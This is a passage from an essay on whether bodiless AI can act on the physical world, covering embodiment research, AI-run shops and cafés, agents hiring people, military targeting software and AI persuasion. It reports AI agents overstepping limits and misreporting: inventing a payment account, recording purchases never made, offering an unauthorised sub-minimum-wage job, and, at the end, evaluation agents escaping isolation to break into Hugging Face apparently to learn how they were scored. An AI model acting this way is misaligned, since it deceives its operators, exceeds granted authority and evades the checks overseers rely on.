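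Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, offers a better example. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor, so his brilliance did not make him powerful. Patel argues that power comes mostly from authority and from the trust that makes people cooperate. But he adds that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire. This complicates any sharp separation of intelligence from power, because an AI can run as many copies. A reader replied to Patel that thousands of copies with shared goals might cooperate as a society does. The copies would still need resources to work with, as Britain had with its coal, ships and army.

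Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be) external" to the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Rewriting its own code would not give an AI a licence to practise medicine, for example. The words "should be" make their view partly a recommendation, because people can remove these limits. A company would do so if it gave an AI agent a bank account, the power to hire and no supervisor.

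The argument about slow adoption also has a large exception. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. A criminal with a program that breaks into hospital computers does not need the hospital to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on strengthening defences across society, which may work but is a different argument from slow adoption.

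### Three answers to Kurzweil

Kelly, Amodei, and Narayanan and Kapoor would all reject the idea that a superhuman AI could transform the world in a day, but none of them thinks the reason is that it lacks a body. If Kurzweil told them that intelligence will find a way, Kelly could reply that it will need trial and error, and can go no faster than the trials allow. Amodei could largely agree with him, provided the AI had some years and didn't have to break the laws of physics. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that many of the ways depend on permissions, budgets and controls that people can withhold.

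If Kelly is right, AI will produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, working inventions will also pile up, waiting for firms, hospitals and regulators. If Amodei is right, both backlogs may form at first but will shrink within a few years as AI improves the experiments and the trials.

Slow progress alone would be weak evidence for any of these views, since the AI might not be good enough yet. An impressive new model would not settle much either. Narayanan and Kapoor say a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of them, because their view is about what happens after a breakthrough. That is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test over a short period. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. If ordinary organisations handed important work to AI within months and reorganised around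 it, that would be more direct evidence against their view.

The best evidence against Kelly would come from his own examples. If an AI designed a fusion reactor from existing data and the first one built worked, he would have badly underestimated how many experiments thinking can replace, although somebody would still have had to build the reactor.

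## What language models know about the physical world

An AI that directs experiments or orders parts through other people has to know something about the physical things involved. If understanding needs a body, a system trained on text should fail wherever meaning depends on the senses or movement. For example, it might discuss contracts sensibly but write nonsense about knots. Researchers can test this prediction without first agreeing on what understanding is.

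A few mistakes about knots would not be enough to confirm that lacking a body limits what language models know, because a weak model makes mistakes about all kinds of subjects. The failures would need to cluster around the senses and movement, and persist as the models get better at other things.

### The octopus and the bear

The clearest prediction that language models would fail to learn meaning came from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn this relation, because its training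 data contain expressions but not intents.

They illustrated this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B.

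The octopus handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it repeats something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus wouldn't know what to suggest. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed in a similar plea.

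The story has proved a poor forecast of what language models could do. A current chatbot will tell A to stop running and can suggest a longer arm for the catapult.

One reason is that the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from, while a language model trains on encyclopaedias, survival guides and instructions for building catapults. These texts relate coconuts to palm trees, hard shells, hammers and typical weights. Someone who knew all these relations but had never seen a coconut might fail to pick one out of a fruit bowl and still give good advice about throwing one. A needed only advice, and Bender and Koller's argument is much weaker there than it is for identifying objects, where it is strong.

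Defenders of the claim about systems trained on form alone could reply that current chatbots are not a fair test of it. Most have trained on images as well as text, and on people's judgements of their answers, which carry information about what those people wanted. This reply preserves the claim, but the claim then no longer covers the systems most people use.

### Looking inside a model

A model could give good answers by repeating phrases from its training data, so researchers also look at its internal activity. While a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a much simpler program used to predict some fact about the world from those numbers. If it succeeds on new examples, the numbers contain information about that fact.

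Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried this with geography. They fed the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, one at a time to Llama-2, a family of models trained on text. For each name, they recorded the numbers in each layer (8,192 per layer in the largest model). To predict latitude, the probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts longitude the same way, with different weights. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the weights on one part of the list, minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty for large weights, and tested the probe on the rest.

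An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average location. The largest model scored 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. A more flexible probe scored only slightly higher on the world map, at 0.93, which suggests that the model held the information in a simple form.

A high score doesn't prove that the model has a map. The model might record only which country each place is in, and the probe might learn where the countries are from its own training. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they fitted the probe. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of all places that the probe put closer to the true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.16, compared with 0.07 when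 the probe was fitted with other places in the country. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position, so the model seems to record more than a list of countries but less than a complete map.

The spelling of a place name is also a clue to its location. A place ending in "-grad", for example, is probably in eastern Europe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a program could predict places' coordinates from short sequences of letters alone, and got an R² of 0.61 for the world. The largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91, which closes about 77 per cent of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect one. For New York, the letters alone gave 0.33, and the published scores of 0.22 to 0.36 are not clearly better. The evidence for a world map in the model therefore holds up against this check, but there is no good evidence for a map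 of New York.

Garg also rechecked a model trained on written moves from the board game Othello. Players flip their opponent's trapped discs to the other colour, but a list of moves does not mention the flips. A program that tracked who placed each disc but ignored flips could correctly label 81 per cent of squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty". A simple probe of the model reached 99 per cent, so the model had learned most of the effects of flipping from the moves. But a simple probe for "black" or "white" scored 74 per cent, below the 80 per cent that the program could reach while ignoring flips. A researcher who tested only for colour might have concluded that the model had learned nothing about the board.

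Even a good probe shows only that information is present in the model. The model may not use it, so researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did some basic tests of this kind on individual neurons. Their result shows that a system can recover much of the layout of the world from text alone, which is more than the octopus argument leads one to expect, though it doesn't show that the model knows what it is like to travel from Paris to Rome.

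### How closely models match people

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues tested the prediction about the senses and movement more directly. They compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

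The ratings covered 18 features. Seven, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine, were not directly related to a particular sense or body part. Six concerned the senses, including smell, touch and awareness of the inside of the body. The other five measured how much people experience a thing through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head or torso. Each model got much the same instructions as the human participants and did the whole task four times.

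People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues calculated how well each person's ratings agreed with every other person's, and then how well each model's ratings agreed with each person's. A model passed on a feature if there was no good evidence that it agreed with people less than they agreed with one another.

The four models passed 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven features unconnected to a particular sense or body part, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for every pass on the senses and movement. It also passed on all seven of the other features, while PaLM passed on only two.

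Defenders of embodiment would predict this pattern, and it is probably the best evidence for their side. But the task is slightly odd for a model. People rating how much they experience a flower through smell can consult their own memory, while a model has to guess what people would answer, so a poor rating might come from not knowing how people use the scale. Xu and colleagues also suggest that people write less about movement than about the senses. If so, the models' weakness may come from a lack of text about movement, which is easier to fix than the lack of a body.

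GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and the other two models were not, so Xu and colleagues could estimate what images add. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with sight, including touch, since we can often feel the things we see. How strongly a feature is connected with sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, but only 26 per cent between the Google models. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the companies changed other things between models. GPT-3.5 also already had a correlation of 0.90 with people on emotional tone, which left little room for improvement.

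Training on images helps models with only some of the properties we can see. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapted psychology experiments that test whether readers picture what a sentence implies. A sentence about an eagle in the sky, for example, implies that its wings are spread. Models trained on both text and images responded to implied colour and shape, but not to implied size, orientation or volume.

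More training can close much of the gap in ratings without giving the model a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) used ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to work out which words it treated as similar in sensory and motor terms, then compared the result with people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after they trained the model on people's ratings of English words.

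The model may simply have learned how people fill in this kind of questionnaire, which would fit with the finding that training it on questions and answers about the senses did little to improve its ratings. But Wu and colleagues also trained a version on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses, not movement, and its match with people's movement ratings in English rose from 0.11 to 0.35. Copying is less able to explain that gain. It seems likely that the model already had some relevant knowledge from text and that the training helped bring it out.

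Newer models show a similar split between what they can report and what they bring up unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere verbal association. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people do. When the mix of answers was compared word by word, no model's correlation with people was above 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97.

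When Chlapanis and colleagues had the models rate words on such qualities directly, the best model came within about 0.1 of human agreement. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at producing human-like associations. This persistent gap may matter more for a novelist than for an engineer, because a model that doesn't produce "fear" as an association for "risk" can still answer correctly when asked whether risks are frightening.

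### What people blind from birth know

People who have never seen are a useful comparison for language models, since they learn about colour mainly from what others tell them. The philosopher John Locke thought they could learn little this way. He argued that a blind man who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat it but wrongly take "yellow" to be a texture.

Blind people know more about colour than Locke thought. Blind adults know that orange is more like red than like blue, and even young blind children know that people can perceive colour only with their eyes, according to research reviewed in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019). The paper also reports a more demanding test, in which 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation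 between the two groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what animals look like from what kind of animal each one is. For example, they can infer that a robin has feathers and wings because it is a bird. They can rarely infer colour this way, since animals as different as swans, sheep and polar bears are all white, and the figure for colour was low. If blind people learned about animals by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest of the three to put into words.

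This knowledge has gaps even where language could easily have filled them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both the blind and sighted groups in that experiment ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color* reports another experiment, in which blind people were less likely than sighted people to know that bananas are yellow.

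In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Some, such as a fairy tale book, work better if they are colourful, and others, such as an instruction manual, do not. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with both blind and sighted people's.

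When explaining their answers, sighted participants tended to mention books they owned, while a blind participant reasoned that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 began its explanation about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had seen none and had presumably picked up the phrase from people who had. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that learned from images, so its answers may not reflect learning from text alone.

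These experiments are strong evidence that language and inference can replace much of what one sense would have provided. They are much weaker evidence that language can replace a whole body, because blind people walk, handle things and hear where sounds come from. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used gestures as often as sighted people to convey objects they could handle, but less often to convey animals. They knew least about the things they had experienced least, and language models similarly do poorly on movement, which they have not experienced. Still, both are far from the total ignorance that Bender and Koller attributed to their octopus.

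### Space and physics

Ratings of words are weak evidence of whether a model can work out where things are. *Show, Don't Tell (2026)* tested this ability with a broad set of spatial tasks. Some models answered in words and others produced pictures. People averaged about 88 out of 100. The best model answering in words, GPT-5.4, scored 61, and the best answering with pictures, GPT Image 2, scored 54.

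| | Perception | Understanding | Reasoning | Interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.4 | 85.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 44.3 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT Image 2 | 69.6 | 47.1 | 41.8 | 56.8 | 54.5 |

The best model scored 51 points below people on perspective, the widest gap on any task. Difficulty putting answers into words can't explain much of this gap, since the model that answered with pictures did worse overall.

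*StateSight (2026)* had models reconstruct spatial arrangements in three tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 59 per cent on the first task, 33 per cent on the second and 28 per cent on the third. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53, 19 and 7 per cent. The scores of the 30 people who took each task also fell from task to task, but much less. Of 19 items that people found easy, both models solved eight and both missed five.

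The size of the gap in mid-2026 is good evidence that models' spatial skill has lagged behind their verbal skill, but only modest evidence about why. One would expect a mind without a body to struggle with perspective, since it has never walked around a table and seen the near cup become the far cup, as a child does thousands of times. The scores could also be low because a model loses spatial detail when it converts a picture into numbers, or because it trained on few examples that show one scene from several sides. Engineers could address either problem without building a robot. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so the gap may now be smaller.

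Video can provide some of what text leaves out. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, mostly at Meta, borrowed a method that psychologists use with babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed pairs of clips to a network that had learned to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. For example, an object might pass behind a screen and reappear in one clip but vanish in the other. The network's predictions were less accurate for the impossible clips, so it had learned something about objects continuing to exist when out of sight. Even a network trained on one week of video did better than chance, while language models that could take in video did little better than guessing.

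That network only watched, like the passenger kittens in Held and Hein's carousel, and it still learned some basic physics. So this kind of knowledge seems to need something richer than text, but not a body. We can't conclude that watching is enough to judge how hard to grip an egg, since a video doesn't show the force.

Some newer systems let a program act as well as watch. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, generates a scene and updates it as the user moves through it. An AI that learned in such a scene would have a simulated body and could walk around a table repeatedly. It would also learn the simulation's errors. If cups sometimes slid through the table, the AI would have no way to find out that real cups don't.

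### Mathematics without a body

The models' weakness at spatial tasks seems odd given what they did in mathematics the same year. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had tried and failed to prove for more than 160 years. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far a standard formula's estimate of the number of primes below a given number can be from the true count.

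Alpöge did a good deal of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The result covers a wider family of functions than the one Riemann wrote about. There is no version of the proof that people can read. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

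The proof is very strong evidence that reasoning at the highest level doesn't require a body. Although Alpöge, who has a body, steered the search, he did so by exchanging ideas with Claude, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude needed a step that came from his hands or eyes.

The proof is much weaker evidence that language models understand the physical world. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean, the language the proof is written in, checks whether each step follows from definitions and earlier results. A system can write steps that pass this check without knowing anything about physical objects such as cups. Bender and Koller could easily accept the proof, because they allow that people also talk about abstract worlds, and in mathematics the definitions are part of the text.

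Another problem solved that autumn concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. A famous question about them had been open for decades. OpenAI released a solution in September, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. Although the equations describe physical flow, the question about them is mathematical. Understanding the equations and pouring a glass of water are separate skills, and a person can have either one without the other.

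### Borrowed embodiment

A defender of embodiment can still reply, as with Moravec's paradox, that Claude learned all of this from people who had bodies. The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez have argued that even mathematics grew out of bodily experience. They trace arithmetic to collecting objects and the idea of a continuous line to moving along a path. If they are right, Claude's knowledge depends indirectly on bodily experience, and its success shows how much people can learn through their bodies.

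This reply is hard to refute, because every leading language model has trained on human writing. AlphaZero comes closest to a counterexample, since it learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. But people gave it the rules, and it learned nothing outside the games they chose, so it does not refute the claim that general intelligence has always had bodies somewhere in its history.

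If language models borrow their knowledge of the physical world from what people have written, that knowledge should be worst where people have written the least. This prediction has held up fairly well so far. Mitch Kapor expected a machine to be caught out by the tacit knowledge that never gets into books, and the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment did worst on movement. Learning about the world through text is also very inefficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, while a toddler learns which of two cups is nearer without reading anything.

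But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that each mind needs its own body. People also get most of their knowledge from others. Hardly anyone has visited the bottom of the ocean, and we don't usually call a geographer's knowledge of it unreal just because a submarine crew collected it. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, borrowing can't mean copying, because nobody had a proof to copy.

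The gaps may also shrink without the models getting bodies. Photographs, videos and ratings have each supplied information that ordinary text left out, and engineers can record more. Ma and Narayanan may still be right that a body is the only practical way to get some kinds of physical intuition, and robots that run on language models test that claim better than any questionnaire.

For an AI that acts through other people, whether its knowledge is correct matters much more than where it came from. A model that can't tell how a room looks from the far side will probably be poor at judging whether a sofa will fit around the bend in a staircase, and would do better to ask the people carrying it.

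## What AI agents without bodies have done in the world

Since 2025, companies have put AI agents in charge of real money, shops and staff. These trials leave little doubt that a system with only a network connection can have material effects, but it is harder to tell how much the results depend on people. An AI that runs a shop for a year may be good at running shops, or the company behind it may be able to keep a shop open under almost any manager.

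We can judge each case by asking who supplied the AI's goal, access, money and helpers. People may deliberately give an AI influence, for instance by connecting it to a bank card, or the AI may gain influence by getting access, money or helpers that nobody decided to give it. Owners can usually take back what they gave, such as by cancelling the card. So an agent that uses its owner's money well is only weak evidence for the more alarming arguments of Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, in which AIs acquire power against people's wishes.

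### Money and contracts

Claude did badly in its first month of running a shop, in 2025. Anthropic had told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was good at finding suppliers, including two that sold Dutch products after an employee asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful goods. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

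Claude made mistakes that a body would not have prevented. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One customer asked why it offered an employee discount when 99 per cent of its customers were employees. Claude called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its steepest loss came from underpricing metal cubes.

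In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The shopkeeper now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and used a web browser to compare suppliers. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers tended to pay more and wait longer, but the quotes were realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The business got a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London, but it was still tiny. One internal message listed sales for the quarter so far as $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000, and misstated the remaining gap by about $64.

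That message came from a second AI agent, which Anthropic had appointed as the shopkeeper's boss. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived. But it also tripled the number of refunds, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the boss, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. This is a problem for arguments like Karnofsky's that rely on the number of copies. Three hundred million copies of one model could do a lot of work, but they would probably be worse at catching each other's mistakes than 300 million different people.

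People deserve some of the credit for the improvement. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper no means of payment, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. People also stopped some of its worst ideas. The agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

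Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, but reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated a machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In these shops, people mostly manipulated the AI, the opposite of what the arguments about AIs recruiting helpers would suggest.

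Later agents seem harder to fool. In 2026 about 25 journalists at Fortune tested one that was buying supplies for a conference, and Lichtenberg reports that it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when it had to handle dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

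Some agents can also commit people to deals without consulting them, as agents based on Claude did in Anthropic's *Project Deal* when they haggled over employees' belongings. Anthropic ran this market four times, and in one run the deals were real, with the goods to be exchanged afterwards. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened similar personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. A Dot that orders a sofa has a material effect when the sofa is delivered, but it relies on the user's account and money, and on a crew to make the delivery.

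An AI would depend less on other people's money if it could earn its own. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index* to measure how much paid freelance work agents can do. They collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and passes if human judges decide that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 per cent in November 2026, and that two other recent models each passed on about 21 per cent.

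This rise is good evidence for one of Karnofsky's assumptions, that AIs could do work people pay for. It is weaker evidence that they could support themselves, because the agents in the test did not have to find clients, negotiate fees or collect payment. A freelancer who fell short on most jobs would soon run out of customers, though an agent might keep some by charging very little. The projects also all end in computer files, such as a drawing of a house, so the test does not show whether agents could get physical work done, such as building the house.

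### Managing a shop and a café

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the office shop, has also given agents employees to manage. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000, a company card and internet access, as Stan describes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by phone and email. Lukas Petersson, the firm's co-founder, said that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon Labs still approves significant purchases.

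In August 2026 Andon Labs reported that Luna had fired an employee for the first time, though with substantial human involvement. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

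The staff supply some of the judgement as well as the physical work. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. He still calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

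Hired people can refuse an AI's instructions. This seemed like a weakness when the question was whether an AI could carry out a secret plan, but it is often an advantage in an ordinary shop. If the AI mistakes an electrical cover for a coaster, the clerk knows to leave it alone, whereas a robot arm that follows every instruction might try to prise it up.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where it put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a $21,000 budget. It told Mona to run a profitable café and work out the details itself. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes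 that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered the bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

An Andon Labs employee blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, Mona can no longer take it into account. A human manager might forget the order too, but would see the boxes of gloves in the storeroom. Brooks built his robots to look at the world again rather than rely on a stored description, and Mona's trouble with the gloves is a good reason to do so. But a camera in the storeroom, or a barista who counts the boxes each week, might solve the problem without giving Mona a body.

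Neither business makes a profit. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's sales. Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate article quoted by Slashdot, and its sales were also far below the cost of running the model. The SFGate reporter had to buy a can of soda from Luna by telephone, even though a clerk at the counter could have sold it faster.

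The losses show that these two agents could not survive without a sponsor. They don't prove that an AI manages badly, since new shops and cafés often lose money under human owners too. Andon Labs supplied the goal, the premises and the money, and it legally employs Luna's staff. The agents had real influence because they made most of the everyday choices, but that influence would end if Andon Labs stopped paying.

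### Hiring strangers for errands

Luna's employees work for an established company, but RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, is meant to let AI agents hire strangers. An agent can search profiles by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay when someone has done it. More than 776,000 people had signed up by the site's own count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). These people were curious or wanted work, but the count doesn't measure how many tasks agents have paid for.

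There seem to have been far fewer jobs than sign-ups. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. About a third had come through channels meant for software, and the rest through the ordinary web page. People had sent 50,953 applications, a median of 29 per listing. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job. One of the researchers applied for a small online task, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

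By the end of May the site had more listings, but few clearly came from AIs. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 981 listings, of which 531 had already been cancelled. Removing advertisements and other entries that did not ask anyone to do a task left 779. About half of these involved doing something in the physical world. The site labelled the requester as human on 676 listings and as an agent or bot on 72, and those 72 came from 20 names. Two rival sites had almost no listings.

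The labels probably undercount agents. In February, every listing that Mehta and Deshkumar traced to a software channel was labelled "human". But a person can use a software channel, and a person may have told an agent exactly what to post. RentAHuman claims, on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to have real projects under way, including an AI-managed laundromat. Some agents have probably hired people for physical errands through the site, but there is little evidence that many have, and none of the listings shows that an agent chose the goal or earned the money.

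People sent tens of thousands of applications to a site that openly advertises AI employers, for jobs with a median pay of $25. If agents hire few people today, the reason is probably not a shortage of willing workers. The applications fit the weaker version of Kurzweil's claim, that the means of acting are plentiful but the intelligence to use them is scarce.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, described an extreme version of this arrangement in a podcast interview, which Al-Sibai reports in *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being “Meat Robots”*. Bricken imagined a future in which AIs can do everything except physical tasks. People would become "human meat robots", wearing earphones and glasses while an AI watched through cameras and told them what to do. His colleague Sholto Douglas said that AIs would not necessarily want this, but he also expected people's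 labour to be valued mainly for the physical work that AI cannot do.

Many warehouse workers already take instructions from software through a headset, so the forecast is plausible for simple, repetitive work. It fits skilled work less well if Dreyfus was right that experts cannot put most of their skill into words. The clerk in San Francisco also does not behave like a "meat robot", since he ignores instructions that make no sense. The forecast assumes that robots will stay bad at physical work long enough for employers to reorganise around people in headsets.

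### Institutions that act on AI output

AI can have much larger effects when an institution that already has people and machines acts on its output. Maven, a system by the software company Palantir, combines military intelligence and helps officers choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

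The role of AI in that strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. On this evidence we can't say whether AI contributed to the children's deaths. If the press reports are right about the ignored warnings, people missed a chance to prevent the strike, whatever the software did.

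Maven's influence came entirely from the armed forces, which supplied the goal, the intelligence, the weapons and the authority to use them. Yet human approval may mean less at this speed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Several teams can work at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. But if officers approve nearly every suggestion after a glance, the software in effect chooses the targets even though the officers are formally in charge, so an institution can hand over influence without deciding to.

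An institution that relies on an AI also solves most of the problems that Luna and Mona face. Soldiers have orders, a budget and working equipment. The case is therefore strong evidence that a system without a body can be involved in enormous physical effects, but very weak evidence that it could cause them without the institution.

### Influence that nobody granted

If nobody has arranged for people to help an AI, it could try to persuade them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested AI persuasion on 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a version instructed to talk them out of the theory, and the rest to a conversation about an unrelated subject.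 After three rounds of messages, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20 per cent on average among those who discussed it, and the effect had not faded two months later.

Many people had thought such beliefs almost impossible to change by argument, so this is good evidence that text from an AI can change minds. It is weaker evidence that an AI could recruit helpers. The researchers chose the goal and found the audience, and the model was usually arguing for something true, with facts to support it. The researchers also did not ask anyone to spend money or break a rule, and most participants still believed their theory afterwards.

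An AI could also gain influence by breaking into other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The main purpose seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

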